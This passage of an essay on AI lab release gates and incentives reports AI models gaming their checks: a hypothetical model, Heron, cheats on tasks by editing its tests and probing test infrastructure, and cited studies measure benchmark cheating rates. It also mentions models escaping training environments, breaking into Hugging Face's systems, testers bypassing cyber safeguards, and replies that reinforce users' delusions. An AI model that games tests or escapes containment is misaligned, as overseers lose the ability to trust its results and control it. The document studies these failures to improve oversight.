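A 1% limit also means little until the lab says what it is 1% of. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites one audit that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from a well-known cybersecurity benchmark and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The paper's own study, on 23 cybersecurity tasks, found it in 37.1% of passes. These studies used different models, tasks and ways of counting. A lab should therefore name the test, the instructions and the denominator when it sets the limit.

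### An invented model at each gate

Suppose a lab plans a model called Heron. Before training it, the lab uses smaller runs to forecast that Heron will solve 20% to 30% of a set of hacking tasks a third of the way through training and up to 45% by the end. Staff attack the isolated environment, find one route out, and close it. The shutdown works in all 60 drills, but 60 drills are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 5%, so the lab adds a separate way to cut the power. Both heads approve the run.

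At the first checkpoint, Heron solves 38% of the hacking tasks. The result is outside the forecast range, so safety staff pause the run. The new forecast for the end of training is 65%, high enough that Heron may cross the lab's cyber threshold. Training resumes two days later without tools, which the lab restores only after installing stricter security.

**Before internal use, the lab puts Heron on hold.** Heron cheats in 31 of 1,000 tasks with planted loopholes, or 3.1%, and the limit is 1%. Staff trace the problem to a scoring program that rewarded the model during training even when it had edited the tests it was supposed to pass. Telling Heron not to cheat might not be enough, because Kouremetis found that his strictest instructions only cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Those instructions also made four of his 22 models cheat more, and some cheating shifted from searching for answers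 online to probing the test's infrastructure.

The lab therefore repairs the scoring program and retrains Heron for three weeks. It then tests the model on 1,000 fresh tasks that include a different kind of loophole, and Heron cheats three times. The lab had allowed for two attempts by requiring 97.5% confidence at each, which keeps the total chance of a wrong pass to about 5%. From this result, the lab can be 97.5% confident that the true rate of cheating is below 0.9%, so staff can start using the model. The lab includes both results in the record for later gates.

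Before giving outsiders limited access, the lab tests Heron and finds that it has crossed the cyber threshold, but the biology tests are inconclusive. The lab treats Heron as if it had crossed the biology threshold too and adds safeguards for both. It then gives access to 50 organisations and a group of outside testers. On the fourth day, the testers get around the cyber safeguards. The lab fixes the weakness and has the testers try again.

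For general release, the lab replays 300,000 conversations and finds 12 replies that reinforce a user's delusions. This puts the true rate below about 1 in 15,000, within the lab's limit of 1 in 10,000. The outside reviewer accepts this but points out that the replayed conversations contain few long tasks with tools. The committee releases Heron as a chatbot and keeps its use as an agent at limited access until the lab has better evidence.

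Two months later the lab gives Heron a memory of past conversations. The rate of replies that reinforce delusions triples, from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 8,000, which is over the limit. Staff switch the memory off that day and send the new version back through the release gate.

### Can gates become paperwork?

They can, and safety cases are especially vulnerable because a team can write a persuasive document about an unsafe model. To check for this, a lab could give its reviewers a safety case with a serious flaw, such as an untested assumption about the monitors, and count how many find it. If few do, the lab should rely less on documents and more on tests that outsiders design.

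A lab can also check its gates by looking at their past decisions. Suppose about 10% of the models that reach the gates need repairs or restrictions. The chance that 30 models in a row would need neither is then about 4%. A lab that has approved 30 in a row without conditions may have excellent models, but it should first find out whether its gates can catch bad ones. Having few complete stops is less worrying, as the FDA's reviews of early trials show.

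### Can a lab move its thresholds?

Labs need some freedom to revise their tests and limits. A benchmark may leak or become too easy, and a better test may show that an old limit was wrong. Google DeepMind may reset an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. A reset can be reasonable when the alert came too early, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether that was the real reason or a convenient excuse.

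The drug companies' practice suggests that a lab should fix each threshold before it sees the results, as AstraZeneca's committees do, and apply any relaxation only to the next model. It should also publish the result under both the old and new thresholds. If a threshold turns out to be too loose, the lab can tighten it immediately.

Comparisons with competitors are harder to control. Google DeepMind may count the weaker safeguards on another company's equally capable model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single release, but every lab can use it. If five labs each release a dangerous model because the other four have, each can calculate that it added little risk, even though together they created all of it. A lab should therefore report the risk from its model alone as well as the risk it adds.

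### Does the work continue elsewhere?

A lab can prevent some harms whatever its competitors do, for example by repairing a model that flatters users, cheats on tasks or escapes from a training environment.

A hold achieves less when other labs are about to offer the same dangerous ability. Google DeepMind says that some of its recommended safeguards have limited value unless the whole industry adopts them. By METR's count, three of the twelve companies with published policies had no conditions for halting a release and four had none for halting development. If a competitor is three months behind, a lab that holds a model because of its hacking ability delays the danger by at most three months. The delay helps only if someone uses it to repair software, as Anthropic intended with its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

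Stopped work can also continue inside the same lab under another name. A team might use the held model's answers to train a new model, or copy the held model's weights into a different project. The hold should apply to every copy of the model, and to any new model that learns from it until the lab shows that the new model does not have the same fault.

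## Rewards and authority for stopping a project

A gate depends on people who are willing to stop a project and have the authority to enforce that decision. Drug companies have often lacked such people. Researchers have been able to study why because trial records show which projects a company continued and how they ended.

### Why weak drug projects survive

Many companies have tried "quick-kill" strategies, in which they decide earlier whether to stop a drug. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) describe one obstacle in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, which is that a team loses little by continuing. Most drugs fail in Phase II, so one more failure attracts little blame, and colleagues may praise the team for persevering. If the team stops before Phase II, it may lose a bonus and will lose the project.

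*Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) measured the effects of bonuses across 3,802 projects at 42 large companies from 2006 to 2020. It used the companies' annual reports to identify which ones tied executives' variable pay to research goals, such as moving a set number of drugs to the next phase. The share that did so rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020, so the practice was spreading while AstraZeneca was giving up its volume targets. The 69% includes companies that rewarded approvals, which are a better goal than a count of trials. At companies with research goals, those goals determined about a quarter of executives' variable pay on average.

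The study compares drugs that a company invented with drugs that it licensed from others. A company pays for a licensed drug up front and again as it advances, so managers examine it more closely. In companies that didn't tie pay to research goals, the company's own drugs passed Phase II more often than licensed ones, by 3 to 11 percentage points depending on the calculation. In companies that did, their own drugs passed less often than licensed ones, by 9 to 13 points. This is a large difference, because the average pass rate was only about 30%.

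The gap showed no clear trend before the bonuses arrived and widened afterwards, which makes it less likely that companies introduced them as a remedy for poor results. Companies with the bonuses also kept more of their own projects going, about one extra after four years and two after nine, when the median company had six. The harm appeared only in Phase II, where the team knows much more about a drug's weaknesses than its managers do. Yearly bonuses had a clear effect, while long-term stock grants mostly did not, although fewer companies used them.

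The result may understate the problem, because a bonus for progress should also push weak drugs through Phase II into Phase III, which would raise the Phase II pass rate. The rate fell anyway, probably because Phase III costs so much that companies closely scrutinize the decision to start it. Hal Barron, then head of research at GlaxoSmithKline, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression."

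A company can also be reluctant to stop because it has nothing else to work on. Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002 in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004). Young companies that had never developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs reached Phase III or won approval. Worse drugs alone would not explain this pattern, because careful managers would have stopped more of them after Phase I. The pattern was stronger in young companies with plenty of cash, which suggests that money let managers postpone a decision they didn't want to make.

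Time already spent on a project has a similar effect. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, compared the planned and actual end dates of more than 10,000 trial projects. The average phase finished almost a year late. A delay one standard deviation longer made a company about 4 percentage points less likely to drop the drug afterwards, from a base of 31%. Because a delay might mean that a promising drug deserved more work, they also looked at delays caused by other trials crowding the same hospitals. Those delays had no obvious connection to the drug's quality, but they made companies just as reluctant to stop.

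The effect of a delay was twice as strong if the chief executive who started the phase was still in charge when it ended. It was also stronger if the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. Delayed projects crowded out new ones, but persistence had some benefits. Companies brought more drugs to market for diseases that lacked treatments, and the extra approvals did not lead to a statistically significant rise in harm to patients. Some of the persistence therefore kept companies from stopping projects they should have continued.

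A frontier lab resembles the young drug companies in that its next flagship model may use much of its computing power, and the lab has no second model of the same size to fall back on. If the findings apply to AI labs, the lab will find it harder to stop a run that is late, expensive and associated with a leader who still works there.

### What drug companies tried

The most cited evidence in favour of early stopping is an analysis of 842 molecules from 416 companies that Ringel and colleagues published in 2013. *R&D productivity* (2014), from the European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, summarises the results. A company's size made no difference to its success. Success correlated most strongly with a high rate of termination before human trials and in Phase I. It also correlated with having long-serving research leaders. This seems to conflict with Guenzel and Liu's finding, though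 a research head who has seen many projects fail may judge better than a chief executive defending one.

The correlation does not mean that a company will improve by stopping more drugs. If it dropped half of its candidates at random, the rest would be no better than before. Companies with good candidates to spare can also be strict more easily, so success may lead to terminations as well as result from them. The finding fits the idea of truth-seeking, but we can't tell from a termination rate why a team stopped.

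AstraZeneca's new rewards and Lilly's separate Chorus unit both gave staff less reason to keep developing weak drugs. But other things changed at the same time, and nobody has isolated the effect of the incentives.

Large companies have also left more early research to start-ups, hoping that outsiders would give up on failures sooner. McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, argue that this can backfire. A start-up with one drug has a strong reason to continue, and its investors often plan to sell the company, so they gain by playing down the risks. Yet Da Rin and colleagues found that 13.6% of licensed projects succeeded overall, compared with 5.3% of companies' own projects. The argument and the finding can both be true if start-ups push their drugs too hard but buyers, who have to spend money and did not invent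 the drugs, turn most of them down. In that case the buyer's scrutiny is the useful check, and a company could apply it to its own projects.

Merck went furthest toward paying scientists to stop projects, at least in its plans. Roberto (2007), a writer on management, quotes a BusinessWeek report that Merck's research head, Peter Kim, was promising stock options to scientists who abandoned losing projects. The report describes only a promise, so it is not evidence that the idea worked. *Celebrating Failure at Drug Companies* (Roberto, 2017) quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of a "drug wake" that Ironwood, a biotech company in Massachusetts, held for a cancelled programme, with home-made cupcakes and a speech thanking the peptide. Such a party can make stopping less shameful, but it doesn't compensate a scientist whose bonus depended on the drug.

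### Who can say no at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are both supposed to put safety ahead of the launch schedule. They differ mainly in who belongs to them and when they see the evidence. The table draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its information on the Trust's power over the board and the rule about its members' stock comes from Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's filing to go public.

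| | Safety Advisory Group | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Members | OpenAI leaders, whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints for renewable one-year terms | Trustees who may not directly hold Anthropic stock |
| When they see the evidence | Before the decision | In regular briefings, and in a Risk Report after management has approved it |
| Usual role | Recommends what to do | Receives the decision |
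| Can they block a model? | No | Only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose |
| Power over outside review | Can ask for independent expert opinions | Can require a review and must approve the reviewers |
| Power over the people who decide | None | Elects a majority of the board |

The Safety Advisory Group is better placed than the board's Safety and Security Committee to catch a mistake early, because it sees test results before each major release. But its members work for the person they may have to contradict. The committee can demand reports, but its directors would first have to learn that something was wrong. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for leaders to overrule the group quietly.

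The Trust is more independent but acts later. Anthropic gave it new powers in April 2026. It can now require an outside review of a Risk Report. Previously, the policy called for one only if the report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. The Trust also approves the reviewers, so managers can't pick friendly ones on their own. However, the review may be private, and the model can stay in use during it. The Trust's strongest power is to replace directors, which is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

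Neither body can impose an ordinary hold. A lab could fix this by letting either one delay a release or training run for 14 days while outsiders examine a specific objection. To prevent a member from using repeated delays as a permanent veto, the lab could allow one hold per objection and require the board to decide at the end of the hold.

### Clauses about competitors

Some safety policies let a lab lower its requirements if a rival does not match them. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the changes to the framework.

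The argument for the clause is that safeguards do little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and a rival's unprotected one would serve them equally well. If all of them would switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards prevent no attacks but still hinder honest security researchers. If 200 would never switch, removing the safeguards helps 200 more attackers. The case for relaxing safeguards therefore depends on how many people would switch, which a lab can only estimate.

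OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, which prevents labs from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. But the least careful lab can still set the standard. If the rival blocks 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 95% to 61% and still be more protective. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

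Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough. The public announcement and the other conditions apply only when OpenAI formally changes its requirements, so a rival's carelessness could influence a routine decision without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

Anthropic handles comparisons with competitors differently. Besides getting the approval of the board and the Trust, it must describe the competitors' safeguards in its Risk Report, along with what it has done to warn the public. It also promises a significant effort to catch up if it has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a much better safeguard and it could do the same at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

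These clauses make most sense for misuse by outsiders, who can choose between models, and no sense for accidents in training. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, equally weak barriers at another lab would not have reduced the harm. A lab should therefore exclude containment and internal use from the clause. For the remaining cases, it could have someone outside the lab confirm what the rival has released, and let each exemption lapse after 90 days unless the board renews it.

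### The October dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, adding that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

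The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about information while doing a job that requires sharing it. Outsiders would need to see the rule, the messages and any earlier permission to judge who was right. A lab can avoid many such disputes by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what its staff may tell the evaluator and who decides unclear cases.

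The dismissals matter for OpenAI's gates whichever account is correct. Eleven days earlier, the company had published its guidelines calling for dissent reports. People will write frank reports only if they believe it is safe, and three dismissals in a safety dispute may make them doubt that.

California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers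 must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

The law leaves gaps. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those to whom an employee can safely report. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a warning about a chatbot that flatters users would normally not count. An employee who wants to warn that a gate's evidence is weak may not yet be able to point to a specific danger.

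Company policies can cover some of those cases. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of possible breaches of its policy, gives staff a choice of recipients and promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In July 2026 it narrowed access to the complete Risk Report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people, and the others still get a minimally redacted version. This limits leaks, but fewer people can notice an omission.

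### Changes a lab could make

A lab could start by no longer tying bonuses to launch dates. This is easy but only partly effective, because staff who own shares still benefit from a launch. If a release raises the share price by 5%, someone with $2 million in stock gains $100,000. The lab can also delay part of each bonus by two years and reduce it if a serious fault emerges that the gate should have caught, but this gives the team a reason to hide such faults. Someone outside the team should therefore decide what counts as a serious fault. For the most severe risks, it would be better to give a veto to people who own no stock, as Anthropic does in a narrow set of cases through its Trust.

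**Credit for stopping.** A bonus for each cancelled project would repeat the drug companies' mistake in reverse. Teams could propose weak training runs just to cancel them, or give up on a model that needed only two weeks of repairs. The lab should give the same credit for a well-supported "go" as for a well-supported "stop", and judge the work before anyone knows how the decision turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the team ran the test most likely to expose a fault and reported the result fully. A team that stops should also keep its computing budget for its next project, so that it isn't penalized for being honest.

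Those reviewers should come from outside the product line, for the same reason that a drug company examines a licensed drug more carefully than its own. Guenzel and Liu's results also suggest passing the decision to someone who did not start the project. Leaders could get around this by choosing agreeable reviewers, so the board or a body like the Trust should appoint them for fixed terms. Reviewers may also object to everything, because people blame them for bad releases and rarely for unnecessary delays. The planted flaws suggested earlier for testing safety cases would expose reviewers who are too agreeable, and adding some sound cases would expose those who object to everything.

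**A public record of gate decisions** would make it harder to overrule reviewers quietly. Each entry would give the threshold, the result, the number of versions tested, the decision, who made it and whether anyone objected. A lab could still leave out inconvenient gates or rename a project to avoid one. It should therefore list its planned gates before a training run starts, so that a missing entry is obvious. It can withhold dangerous details if it discloses the omission, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, and the same auditor could compare the public record with internal records.

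The lab could also score the forecasts that people make at gates. Before a release, each decision-maker would estimate, for example, the chance that outside testers will get around the cyber safeguards within 30 days. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected penalty is:

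p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the person reports their real belief. Someone who believes the chance is 40% expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report 40% and 0.33 if they report 10%.

A financial stake in the release can easily outweigh that incentive. If the lab deducts $10,000 for each point of penalty, understating the risk costs the forecaster $900 on average. But if the forecaster would gain $100,000 from the release, and the lower estimate makes it 10 percentage points more likely, understating the risk brings in $10,000 on average. Scoring therefore works best for people who don't profit from the release. The forecaster also shouldn't choose the questions or be able to influence whether testers report a success.

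Scoring forecasts has two other limits. If the lab holds a model back, it never learns whether a forecast about the release was right, so it should also ask forecasters about things it can check whether or not it releases the model, such as whether an outside team will find a serious fault in it. Scoring also gives forecasters almost no incentive to report the chance of a rare disaster accurately. Someone who believes the chance is one in 1,000 but reports one in 10,000 adds less than a millionth of a point to their expected penalty. For those risks, the lab has to judge the forecaster's reasons, because it can't wait for the outcome.
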